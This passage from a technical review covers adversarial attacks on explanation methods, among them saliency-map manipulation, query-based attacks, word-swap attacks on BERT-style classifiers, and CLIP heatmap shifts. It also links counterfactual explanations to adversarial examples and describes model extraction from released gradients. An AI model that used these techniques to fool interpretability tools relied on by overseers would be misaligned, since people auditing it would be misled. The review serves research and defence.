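They attacked six explanation methods, using 100 ImageNet images for each. The methods were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, guided backpropagation, which removes negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, and pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by patterns learned from data. For each attack, they picked two images at random and tried to give one the explanation of the other. In their main illustration, a photograph of a dog gets the saliency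 map of a cat. Another target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

The attack came close to the target for all six methods. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the outputs was about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained similar results with three other networks and with CIFAR-10. Someone who monitors only the predictions would therefore see almost no change.

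### Slope and curvature

Inputs with the same score form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map, and the input gradient is perpendicular to it. An evasion attacker moves across contours to change the score, so success depends on how steep the slope is. An explanation attacker keeps the score constant by moving along a contour and needs the gradient to change direction, which depends on how sharply the contour curves.

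A model with two features shows the difference. Let the score be

S(x) = x₁² + x₂²

The contours are circles around the origin, and the gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂). The table compares two perturbations of the starting point (0.1, 0), each with L2 length 0.141.

| Move | New input | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | (0.2, 0) |
| Across the contours | (0.241, 0) | 0.058 | (0.48, 0) |
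| Along the contour | (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | (0, 0.2) |

Moving the input across the contours makes the score almost six times as large but leaves all the credit with the first feature. All the credit shifts to the second feature when the input instead moves along the contour, which keeps the score at exactly 0.01.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on such shifts. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1, so that it records only direction. For two points on the same contour,

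‖n(x′) − n(x)‖ ≤ λ · d

where λ is the largest curvature of the contour in the region and d is the length of the shortest path between the points along the contour. In the example, n changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a change of √2 ≈ 1.41. A circle of radius 0.1 has a curvature of 1/0.1 = 10, and the path is a quarter of the circle, with length 0.157. The bound is therefore 1.57, slightly above the actual change.

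The path length d can be much greater than the straight-line distance between the two images. If a contour folds back on itself, two almost identical inputs may be far apart along it, and the bound then allows their explanations to differ completely.

A contour's curvature is the second derivative along the contour divided by the length of the gradient, so it also depends on how steep the score is. In the same model, the second derivative is 2 both near the origin and at the point (1, 0), but the gradient is ten times as long at (1, 0). The curvature there is 2/2 = 1, compared with 2/0.2 = 10 near the origin, so a perturbation of 0.141 along the contour changes the direction of the gradient by only 0.141, a tenth as much as before. An explanation can therefore be easiest to change in flat parts of the model, where a small perturbation has the least effect on the score.

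The proof for deep networks follows the same logic. It first bounds the second derivatives of a softplus network by β times a constant that depends on the weights. Dividing by the smallest gradient length in the region then bounds the curvature, and adding up the turning along the path gives λ ≤ βC for some constant C. A smaller β guarantees more stable explanations, so Dombrowski and colleagues propose smoothing as a defence.

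The guarantee is probably loose in practice. C contains products of weight sizes across all the layers, which can be very large in a deep network. As β grows and softplus approaches the ReLU, βC grows without limit, so the theorem gives no bound for ordinary ReLU networks. It also covers only the gradient explanation. The attack worked on LRP and pattern attribution too, and Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar theory to apply to such methods but have not proved it.

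### The angle between the two attacks

Curvature is useful to an explanation attacker only if the directions that turn the gradient leave the score alone. Ghorbani and colleagues investigated this with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the score. For a small perturbation,

change in gradient ≈ Hessian · δ

The direction that changes the gradient most is the Hessian's first singular vector, and the direction that changes the score most is the gradient itself. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with softplus units, the two directions were generally close to perpendicular. A similar test on influence functions gave the same result.

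Two random directions in the space of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values each, are also nearly always within a few degrees of perpendicular. The measurement therefore shows that the two directions are largely unrelated, which is all the attacker needs, but it does not reveal any special structure in the network.

Ghorbani and colleagues also calculate the angle between the gradient and the direction in which the explanation is most fragile, for a network with one hidden layer whose neurons are assumed to have perpendicular weight vectors. The gradient combines the weight vectors of all the neurons, while the most fragile direction is the weight vector of a single neuron. If 100 such neurons contributed equally to the gradient, the angle would be about 84 degrees.

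A network with a single neuron has the score S = h(w · x) for some curve h, so its gradient is always a multiple of w. Changing the input therefore changes every attribution by the same proportion, and the map would stay exactly the same after the attack's own scaling to a total of 1. Ghorbani and colleagues nonetheless use this case to argue that fragility grows with the number of features, because the attributions can change by a proportion that depends on the sum of the absolute weights.

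An explanation can also change when the model has no curvature. The bank's loan model is linear, so its gradient is the same for every applicant. Suppose the refused applicant, with a salary of €30,000, reports one extra loan and one pet. The loan lowers the score by 0.4 and the pet raises it by 0.4, so the score stays at −0.7. But gradient times input changes from (3.0, −0.8, 0) to (3.0, −1.2, 0.4), because it depends on the input as well as the gradient.

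Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention weights to decide how much each part of the input contributes to the next layer, and some people read these weights as an explanation. The softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) argues that curvature does not govern how stable these weights are, and proves that the largest possible change depends on how concentrated they can become. If a layer could only spread its weights evenly, no perturbation could change them. If it can put all its weight on one word, an attacker might move that weight to another word, a change of length 1.41. The result limits how far the weights can move, but doesn't establish how large a perturbation the attacker needs.

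### Attacks without the model's gradient

Both of the original attacks need white-box access. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced AttaXAI, which needs only the model's outputs and its explanation maps. It pursues the same goal as Dombrowski and colleagues' attack but estimates the gradient from samples:

1. Draw a set of random perturbations of the current image.
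2. Query the model for the outputs and explanation of each perturbed image.
3. Score each one by its distance from the target map and the change in the outputs.
4. Move the image towards the perturbations with better scores, and repeat.

Tamam and colleagues tested five explanation methods and four combinations of network and dataset, with 100 pairs of images per test and 50,000 queries per attack. All the images kept their labels, and the explanations came close to their targets.

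Many attacks improved little after about 25,000 queries. With the VGG16 network and ImageNet, going from 10,000 to 50,000 queries reduced the average error in the explanation by about a third but more than tripled the average distance from the original image. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may therefore do better to stop early. The attacker also needs a service that returns a full explanation map with every query and accepts tens of thousands of slightly different copies of one picture.

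*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a faster method of the same name, which takes one step and needs neither a search nor the gradient. Suppose a network identifies a picture as a dog, with cat as its second choice. The attacker takes a picture that the network confidently identifies as a cat, requests its explanation, and faintly blends the pixels it marks as most important into the dog picture. The attacker needs a collection of pictures to choose from and cannot pick the resulting explanation.

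Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with random noise on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, an image transformer. They measured the total absolute change in the explanation as a percentage of the original explanation's total size. The table shows their ImageNet results when the attacker blends in the top 10% of the positively attributed pixel values at a strength of 3%. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over several baselines to approximate Shapley values.

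| Network | Explanation | Change under eXIAA | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Saliency map | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| ViT-B16 | Saliency map | 49.8% | 23.6% |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% | 31.5% |

The network's confidence changed by only about one percentage point in these tests, and by less than five on average except at higher blending strengths. But on ResNet-18, noise alone would have produced most of the effect on the explanation. When the attacker blended in only the top 1%, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP explanation by 15.1% and the attack changed it by 11.5%, even though the attack altered the images slightly more. On ViT-B16, the attack clearly changed the explanation more than noise did, at least by a measure that adds up the changes in individual pixels and does not capture where the highlighting moved.

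### Attacks on explanations of text

To change a text classifier's explanation, an attacker has to swap words, as in evasion attacks on text. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduces TextExplanationFooler, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs and explanations. It first hides each word in turn and records how much the explanation changes. Starting with the words that had the largest effect, it then tries replacements with similar meanings and the same part of speech. For each word, it keeps the replacement that changes the explanation most without changing the label, and it stops when it has replaced a set share of the words.

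Ivankay and colleagues tested saliency maps, integrated gradients and attention weights on five datasets and six types of network, including the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. None of the networks or explanation methods was immune. Perturbations computed for one network or explanation method also worked against others, so an attacker may not need access to the system under attack.

In one example, a classifier put a news item in the category "World" with a probability of 0.99 before the attack and 0.97 after it, but the correlation between the two explanations was −0.07, which means they were essentially unrelated. The attack had replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which made the sentence about a different politician. Its other changes, such as "rumania" for "romania", were harmless. In a movie review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage", and the correlation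 between the explanations was 0.18. A careful reader would probably notice most of these swaps, and it may be correct for an explanation to change when the meaning of the sentence does.

*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) addresses this weakness by using a language model to generate candidate replacements that suit the context. It also measures the change in the explanation relative to how noticeable the swaps are, a text version of the local Lipschitz estimate. The attack changed explanations more than earlier attacks did and produced more fluent sentences.

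### Attacks on models that combine images and text

CLIP scores how well a text describes an image. To explain a score, users can divide the image into patches and draw a heatmap of how closely each patch matches the text. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, introduced X-Shift, an attack that changes which patches the heatmap highlights. The attacker chooses a second description, such as "ground" for a picture of a bench, then searches for a change to the image that makes some patches match this description better and the others match it less well, while trying to keep "bench" as the prediction for the whole image. Babadi and Karimipour call this a grey-box attack, but it follows the model's input gradient, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. This is realistic because CLIP's weights are public.

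Babadi and Karimipour divide the number of patches that the two sets of top patches share by the number that appear in at least one set. Their averages for three versions of CLIP imply that roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed in the top set on ImageNet, 71% to 76% on MS-COCO and 84% to 93% on Flickr30k. The explanations did change, but they overstate the effect when they conclude that an attacker can manipulate the explanations arbitrarily. In most cases, perturbations computed for one version of CLIP had a smaller effect on the others.

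The evidence that the predictions stayed the same is also weaker than it looks, because the label can change even when the probabilities barely do. The largest change in any class's probability averaged 0.004 or less. But in a separate comparison on two images, FGSM and PGD changed the label in every case with probability changes of only 0.0014 to 0.0061. X-Shift kept the label for both images in that comparison.

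FGSM and PGD changed the heatmaps more than X-Shift did, but they used an L∞ budget of 128/255, while X-Shift used 4/255. This fits the distinction between moving across contours and moving along them, because a large step across contours can pass through regions with quite different gradients. The comparison does not show how an evasion attack would change the heatmap at 4/255.

### Which explanations resist best

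No explanation method has consistently been the most robust. Integrated gradients were the most stable in Ghorbani and colleagues' tests. In Tamam and colleagues' tests, the plain gradient was the easiest to manipulate and guided backpropagation was usually the hardest. With VGG16 and ImageNet, the error between the achieved and target explanations was about ten times larger for guided backpropagation than for the other methods. On the Inception network, however, guided backpropagation was among the easiest to manipulate.

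The choice of measure may explain part of this ranking. Tamam and colleagues compared methods by mean squared error, which tends to be smaller for maps that spread importance thinly over many pixels, as gradient maps often do. They observed that a smaller distance did not always mean a more convincing attack.

The tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an explanation's stability depends as much on the network as on the explanation method. In the eXIAA results above, DeepLIFT SHAP changed less than the saliency map on ResNet-18 but much more on ViT-B16. Mehrpanah and colleagues add that stability depends heavily on how the network was trained, including the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and that earlier work has largely failed to report this. Two studies using the same type of network could therefore rank the same explanation methods differently. Kiourti and colleagues want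 tests to expose the weaknesses of the explanation method rather than those of the network, and they use a generative network to produce the similar inputs for such tests.

A proof could settle the question for a particular method, which attacks cannot do. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) presents an attribution method as certifiably robust, meaning that there is a proven limit on how much an attacker can change the explanation. The method applies to classifiers that combine many predictions, each based on a random part of the input, so it does not help explain an ordinary network. One experiment checks whether the 20 highest-ranked words include the harmful request hidden in a jailbreak prompt. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the method scored 0.64 against 0.63 for ordinary Shapley values on one type of jailbreak, and 0.38 against 0.19 on another. However, jailbreak prompts are not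 attempts to change an explanation.

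## Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A bank that explains a refusal with a counterfactual looks for the closest form it would have approved. An attacker using DeepFool looks for the closest image that a network labels differently. Both are solving versions of the same problem:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y′)

Here x′ is the altered input and y′ is the desired output. The distance d measures how far x′ is from the original input, d′ measures how far the model's output is from y′, and λ sets how much d′ counts relative to d. Freiesleben traces this formula both to Szegedy and colleagues' work on adversarial examples and to a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who first proposed counterfactual explanations for machine learning. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Researchers have since disagreed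 about whether the two really differ.

### Distance, realism and meaning

Wachter and colleagues thought work on adversarial examples used the wrong distances. If loans and pets could take any value, the closest approved form for the loan applicant, whose score is −0.7, would depend on the norm as follows.

| Norm | Change in salary | Change in loans | Change in pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | +€3,900 | −0.39 | +0.39 |
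| L2 | +€5,300 | −0.21 | +0.21 |
| L1 | +€7,000 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is advice a person could follow. Wachter and colleagues recommended the L1 norm because minimizing it changes few features. They also divided each feature's change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies between people.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reply that changing only a few features is not enough to make an explanation. They cite an attack that made a network misclassify most of the images tested by changing a single pixel in each. The change is as sparse as possible and people can see it, but it does not explain the network's classification.

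Wachter and colleagues also argued that adversarial images are unrealistic. They relied on the philosopher David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, in which "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds. They held that an image with adversarial noise does not belong to any possible world. Browne and Swift accept that such noise is unlikely to occur by chance, but people can add it on purpose. Some adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

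Browne and Swift conclude that the two problems are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in whether the features mean anything to people. People understand "salary" but learn little from the redness of one pixel. Browne and Swift suggest that counterfactuals for images could use a network's internal units instead, if researchers can work out what these units represent. An explanation might then be that a network labelled a picture "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps had a value of 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car". Some units seem to have a clear meaning, such as one that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but others respond to cats, foxes and cars alike.

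The loan applicant's two invented pets are a problem for this account if it is meant to separate explanations from attacks. "You would have got the loan if you had two pets" is easy to understand and shows the applicant that the bank's model has a silly rule. Browne and Swift would probably count it as an explanation, since they count counterfactuals that give race or gender as the reason for a decision. But an application that claims two pets is an attack if the applicant has none. Knowing whether the features are meaningful therefore helps us determine whether a change can explain a decision, but not whether it can deceive the model.

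Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, take a third position, quoted by Freiesleben, that the optimisation problems are similar but "the desiderata are different". An attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while a person who wants advice needs a change to a few features that they can alter, leading to a realistic result.

Freiesleben objects that these requirements depend on people's intentions, and argues that a definition should not. An attacker may prefer a realistic input because it arouses less suspicion, and an applicant may ask for a counterfactual in order to cheat. The objection seems right for the altered input, which is a list of numbers, but less so for the attack, since people ordinarily distinguish fraud from an honest mistake by intention, even when both produce the same false form.

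### The argument from a perfect classifier

Freiesleben proposes defining a counterfactual as the closest input to the original that the model labels differently, whether or not the new label is correct. An adversarial example, under this proposal, only has to be within some distance ε of the original, but the model must misclassify it.

To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ, Freiesleben imagines an image classifier that gives the correct label to every image that has one. A search for a counterfactual to a handwritten 3 might still find a similar-looking 9 that the classifier correctly labels as a 9. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because it makes no mistakes.

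The argument works only if adversarial examples have to be misclassified. Browne and Swift's formal definition requires only a different label and the smallest possible change, so the 9 would satisfy it. But they also describe adversarial examples as inputs that make a network misclassify, and few people would call a correctly labelled 9 an attack. The argument therefore succeeds against them, although it depends mostly on the definition of an adversarial example, which the perfect classifier only illustrates.

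It is also optimistic to assume that the closest counterfactual would be the similar-looking 9. People cannot agree on many of the shapes between a clear 3 and a clear 9, and the imagined classifier could give these any label and still be perfectly accurate. The closest counterfactual could well be one of them. It would not be an adversarial example, since it has no true label, but it would explain little.

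Even a perfect model would not prevent fraud. Suppose the bank's model approved truthful applicants if and only if they would repay. An applicant who earns €30,000 could still type in €37,000. If people who really earn €37,000 and have two loans do repay, the model has classified the form correctly, so the form is not an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition. The bank has still approved the wrong person. In this case, the false form is exactly the one that the bank would give as a counterfactual explanation.

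Inventing pets differs from inventing a salary only if pets are irrelevant to repayment. In that case, an applicant who really had two pets, and the same salary and loans, would also fail to repay, so the model misclassifies the form even if everything on it is true. If pet owners did repay more often, the model might classify the form correctly, and only the applicant's claim would be false.

Freiesleben considers the closeness condition less important, but it helps keep irrelevant features out of explanations. Suppose the closest approved application differs from the original only in salary, and a slightly more distant one also changes the applicant's gender, which the model ignores. An explanation based on the second application would make gender look like a cause of the refusal. An attacker doesn't need to avoid this error and may prefer a more distant input, because it is more likely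 to fool other models too. Strictly speaking, most adversarial examples are therefore not counterfactuals. Freiesleben describes them more loosely as misclassified counterfactuals that may lie further from the original.

This account also helps explain why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images and usable counterfactuals for tabular data. Realistic images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those of different classes are usually far apart. A nearby image with a different label is therefore likely to be unlike the training data, and the model is often wrong on such images. Tabular data has fewer features, with simpler relationships between them, and researchers often add constraints to the search that keep the result realistic.

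Better distance measures might reduce the number of adversarial images, but Freiesleben doubts that they would remove the problem. Many adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would treat them as close. The deeper cause may be that the network has not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart.

### Decisions without a true label

A true label does not always exist. Browne and Swift distinguish predictions that someone can check, such as the price of a house, from decisions that create the result, such as whether a person gets a loan or bail. They say such decisions have "no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision".

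If they are right, no loan form can be misclassified, so none can be an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition. This would exclude the two invented pets, although Freiesleben uses them as an example of an adversarial attack.

Repayment could serve as the true label. The bank decides whether to lend, but whether the applicant would repay is a question about the world, so Browne and Swift's claim seems too strong here. But the bank only sees whether the people it approves repay, so it can learn that it approved someone who didn't repay, but not whether someone it refused would have repaid.

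Freiesleben suggests another definition, which does not need a label for each input. An adversarial example could be a small change that alters the prediction through features with no causal effect on the true outcome. Claiming two pets on a loan application would qualify if pets do not affect repayment, whereas a real increase in salary would not. The definition fits the loan case well, but it requires at least partial knowledge of what causes what. For images, Freiesleben thinks causal models may have to describe objects, because individual pixels are the wrong level of description.

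### Counterfactuals for a linear score

For a linear model, the relation between the methods can be worked out exactly. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare attacks with the method of Wachter and colleagues, which for a target score s and the L2 norm minimises

(S(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²

The constant λ now multiplies the distance. Verma and colleagues multiply the output by it, so a small λ here corresponds to a large one in their version.

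Let m = s − S(x) be the gap between the target and the current score. If the score is linear with weights w, the expression becomes (w · δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖². Its gradient with respect to δ is zero when

(w · δ − m) w + λδ = 0

The solution has to be a multiple of w. Writing δ = kw gives k(‖w‖² + λ) = m, so

δ = m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

This step raises the score by m · ‖w‖² / (λ + ‖w‖²), which is less than m if λ is positive. The counterfactual therefore stops short of its target, and the shortfall disappears only as λ approaches 0. In that limit the step is m · w / ‖w‖². If the target is the decision boundary, then s = 0 and m = −S(x), and this is exactly the DeepFool step. The limit is necessary because setting λ to 0 would remove the distance term and make every point on the boundary an equally good solution.

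An earlier preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues instead sets λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), intending to reach the target exactly, but the derivation omits a factor of 1/λ. With the correct formula, this value closes only a fraction 1 − 1/‖w‖² of the gap. The version published in 2022 has the correct step and takes λ to 0.

This holds for a target of 0 in the three-feature model used earlier, where w = (3, −1, 0.5), ‖w‖² = 10.25 and the score at the input (1, 2, 2) is 1.

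| λ | Counterfactual step | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 10.25 | (−0.146, +0.049, −0.024) | 0.500 |
| 1.108 (the preprint's value) | (−0.264, +0.088, −0.044) | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | (−0.290, +0.097, −0.048) | 0.010 |
| Limit as λ → 0 | (−0.293, +0.098, −0.049) | 0 |

The error matters more when the weights are small. For the loan model, ‖w‖² is 1.32 and the preprint's value of λ is 4.125, and using this value closes only 24% of the gap. The applicant's score would rise from −0.7 to −0.53, and the bank would still refuse the loan. If ‖w‖² were below 1, λ would be negative, so the search would reward distance instead of penalising it.

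Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove limits on how far apart the solutions can be for other values of λ. The limits are tighter when the original score is close to the target, so counterfactuals and adversarial examples should be most alike for inputs near the decision boundary. These results are exact for linear models and approximate for others.

### Tests on income, bail and credit data

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on three datasets. Adult has records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS has records of 10,000 defendants, and the task is to decide whether to release them on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. The models were logistic regressions and small neural networks. In every search, the goal was to turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one.

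Besides the gradient methods, the comparison included two methods that use a generative model, which learns to turn short codes into realistic records. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and NAE, an attack, both look for a small change in the code that produces a record with a different label. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE holds no features fixed.

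The table gives the average Spearman rank correlation between the counterfactual and adversarial perturbations for the neural networks.

| Counterfactual method | Attack | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | DeepFool | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Generative | NAE | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gradient | NAE | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
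| Generative | Carlini–Wagner | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Generative | DeepFool | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Counterfactual and attack methods that search in the same way have correlations of 0.92 to 1.00, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for those that search differently. How a method searches seems to matter more than whether it was meant to explain a model or fool it.

The near-perfect match between C-CHVAE and NAE is largely unsurprising, because Pawelczyk and colleagues used the same generative model for both and let C-CHVAE change every feature. They had shown that the two objectives are identical under these conditions, so the result mainly confirms that two random searches for the same thing find similar answers.

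The correlations for the logistic regressions were surprisingly low, between 0.88 and 0.95. In a linear model, the ideal gradient counterfactual and both attacks are all multiples of w, whatever the value of λ, so the correlation should be exactly 1. Practical details probably explain the difference, such as the optimiser used for the counterfactuals and the Carlini–Wagner attack's requirement that features stay between 0 and 1.

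The experiments also treated every feature as changeable, including age, race and gender. This makes the methods look more alike than they would be in practice. If x₁ in the three-feature model is again a fixed age, the smallest L2 change a counterfactual explanation can use is (0, +0.8, −0.4). Its Spearman correlation with the unrestricted attack is 0.5, compared with 1 if x₁ could change.

Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their analysis can include fixed features if the search uses only the gradient for the other features. An attack can be restricted in the same way, and if both the search and the attack hold age fixed, for example, their steps are again identical.

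### Constraints that should keep them apart

Verma and colleagues describe conditions that researchers have added to the shared problem to make counterfactuals more useful. Besides requiring closeness and the desired output, the search can limit which features may change, penalize changing many features or leaving the data manifold, and respect causal relations between features.

Restricting a counterfactual search to a list of changeable features prevents useless advice, such as telling an applicant to become ten years younger, but it can also hide discrimination. Verma and colleagues point out that a model is biased if changing a legally protected feature alters its prediction. A search that never changes these features will not reveal this bias, so an explanation auditor might want to remove the restriction. The restriction also doesn't rule out changes to features such as pet ownership,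 since an applicant can easily get a pet or falsely claim to have one.

Keeping x′ near the data manifold rules out combinations of features absent from the model's training data. Verma and colleagues illustrate this with two routes across a decision boundary, the shorter of which leaves the region of realistic data while the longer stays inside it. For images, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) passes attacks through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the fine noise and unrealistic changes that attacks usually produce. The result serves as a counterfactual explanation even for a network with no special defence against attacks.

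A realistic input can still be deceptive. Many people have a salary of €30,000, two loans and two pets, so a false form with these details would pass any test of realism. NAE, which was designed as an attack, uses the same kind of constraint as C-CHVAE.

*Causal constraints* account for the side effects of a change. Verma and colleagues give the example of a new degree, which takes time to earn and so also makes the applicant older. Suppose the loan applicant could get a better-paid job only by borrowing money for a car. The extra loan would lower the score by 0.4, so the applicant would need a raise of €11,000 instead of €7,000. Freiesleben adds that the bank may still refuse an applicant who has followed the advice, because of the applicant's age by then or because the bank now uses a different model.

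An applicant who lies avoids these side effects, since typing a higher salary does not require a car or several years of work. Causal constraints therefore separate the honest applicant's options from the attacker's better than the other constraints do, but they require knowing the causal relations.

### Recourse that changes the true outcome

In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) turn Freiesleben's condition about misclassification into a requirement for good recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better decision. They call recourse non-adversarial if the new input is close to the original, changes the model's prediction and has a true label that matches the new prediction. They do not require the new input to be the closest one that changes the prediction, so every adversarial example counts as recourse, and non-adversarial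 recourse is what remains after removing the misclassified cases.

They have in mind a model that scores loan applications while human experts make the final decision. Such arrangements are plausible because European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. An applicant who makes changes that satisfy the model but not the experts has wasted the effort.

Leemann and colleagues tested three recourse methods and three attacks on neural networks trained on four datasets, which covered law school admissions, two kinds of credit and criminal records. They had no experts to ask, so they simulated them with a separate classifier. Using only some of the features, it found the five most similar cases in data reserved for this purpose and took a majority vote. They treated its answers as the true labels.

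They also accounted for applicants who try again. If the first change satisfied the model but not the simulated experts, the applicant made it 10% larger with each retry, in the same direction. After five retries, the change was 61% larger than at first.

The PGD attack and DiCE, a recourse method that generates several different counterfactuals, usually produced the best advice. The Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool also often did better than the method of Wachter and colleagues. Leemann and colleagues attribute the attacks' advantage to the size of their changes. Attacks tend to change the input more than necessary, whereas many recourse methods stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary.

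Freiesleben's two conditions are in tension. The closest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, where a small error in the model can make the new label wrong. Requiring the smallest change shows the model's rule most clearly, but it also makes a misclassification more likely. Someone who wants advice that will convince an expert should therefore choose a counterfactual further past the boundary than someone who only wants to know why the model rejected the input.

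The choice of distance mattered less than Wachter and colleagues had expected. Leemann and colleagues derived weights that steer changes towards features likely to affect the true label. The weights helped slightly in most cases, but the differences on the admissions data were not statistically significant. Changing the model had a larger effect. When they trained logistic regressions on data with a quarter of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but applicants needed more retries. Adversarial training improved the results substantially on the admissions data and less on the other datasets.

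Because the simulated experts were another classifier, the experiment measures agreement between two models, not whether anyone would repay a loan. The simulated experts also used fewer features than the models, which assumes that the omitted features are irrelevant. This is reasonable for information about pets, but real experts might disagree about the other omitted features.

Leemann and colleagues also describe a stricter approach by König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, who use causal knowledge to recommend changes that improve the true outcome and not just the prediction. The bank could then recommend paying off a loan if that makes repayment of the new one more likely, but it could not recommend getting two pets, even if the applicant really got them and the model then approved the loan.

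## Explanations as tools for making, diagnosing and detecting evasion attacks

A counterfactual explanation can show a loan applicant what to falsify. Attributions can also help attackers, by showing which features are worth changing. They can help researchers work out why an attack succeeded and help defenders recognise altered inputs. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in computer security and found that some offer explanations to a system's users without considering that attackers will see them too.

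### Choosing which pixels to change

Simonyan and colleagues had introduced saliency maps to show what a network responds to. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, turned them into a way of choosing which pixels to attack. Their attack aims for a chosen class t and tries to change as few pixels as possible. It needs the network's weights, because it uses two rates for each pixel i:

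Aᵢ = ∂Sₜ/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the target class's score changes

Bᵢ = Σ ∂Sⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other classes j, the rate at which their combined score changes

A pixel is worth brightening if Aᵢ is positive and Bᵢ is negative. Its saliency is Aᵢ · |Bᵢ| in that case and zero otherwise.

Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack evaluates pixels in pairs and adds their rates. In an example from the paper, one pixel has A = 5 and B = 0.1 and narrowly fails the second condition. Another has A = −0.5 and B = −6 and fails the first. Their sums, A = 4.5 and B = −5.9, meet both conditions and give the pair a saliency of 26.55.

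1. Compute the gradient of every class's score at the current image.
2. Find the pair of pixels with the highest saliency.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness.
4. Repeat until the network predicts the target class or the attack has changed 14.5% of the pixels.

Papernot and colleagues made 270,000 attempts on handwritten digits, and 97.10% reached the target class. The successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels instead worked only 64.7% of the time. The changes were visible as speckles, but when an attack had changed less than about 14% of the pixels, participants in an online test still identified 90% of the digits correctly, compared with 95.3% of unaltered ones.

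The map seems to capture more than quirks of the network. When the attack started from a blank image, the results for the target classes 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly looked like those digits. But the attacker doesn't need the map to be a good explanation, since a misleading one only means changing some extra pixels.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the saliency map as an interchangeable part of an attack. DeepFool's rule for choosing a direction can serve as a saliency map, and other attacks use the gradient unchanged. The paper also points out that the saliency-map attack and DeepFool need a gradient for every class, which means 1,000 gradients per step on ImageNet, and that researchers had largely overlooked this extra computation.

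Newer attacks use other attributions. *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (2026) describes an attack that changes pixels with large SHAP values the most. The attack caused 73% of images to be misclassified, compared with 52% for FGSM, a weak baseline. On a set of animal faces, the rates were 98% and 69%. However, the two attacks measure their budgets on different scales (50 or 60 for the SHAP attack and 0.2 for FGSM), so it is unclear from these figures which is stronger for perturbations of the same size.

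The method can also work outside images. Some security tools compare compiled programs to find similar code. *Explainer-guided Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Binary Code Similarity Detection Models* (2025) used explanations to decide which instructions to target, and its attacks succeeded more often than a baseline in almost all tests. They usually added about as much code as the baseline did, although in one test they added 152 instructions and the baseline added 83.5.

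### What a released explanation gives away

An attacker who can only query a model can learn much more if the service returns explanations as well as outputs. The bank's toy model is an extreme case. When the bank returned only scores, an attacker had to submit four forms to copy the model. If the bank also returned the gradient, one form would reveal all three weights, and subtracting their contribution from the score would give the constant −2.9.

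*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) notes that one gradient is enough to reconstruct any linear model. For a network with one hidden layer of h units and d input features, the number of gradients needed grows like h log h, under certain assumptions, while the number of labels needed grows at least like d · h. Using gradients therefore reduces the number of queries most for inputs with many features, such as images. In an experiment with a network that classifies handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only labels.

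Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, another review with that label, warn that such comparisons often mix several causes. They define the contribution of an explanation as

gain = success with outputs and explanations − success with outputs alone

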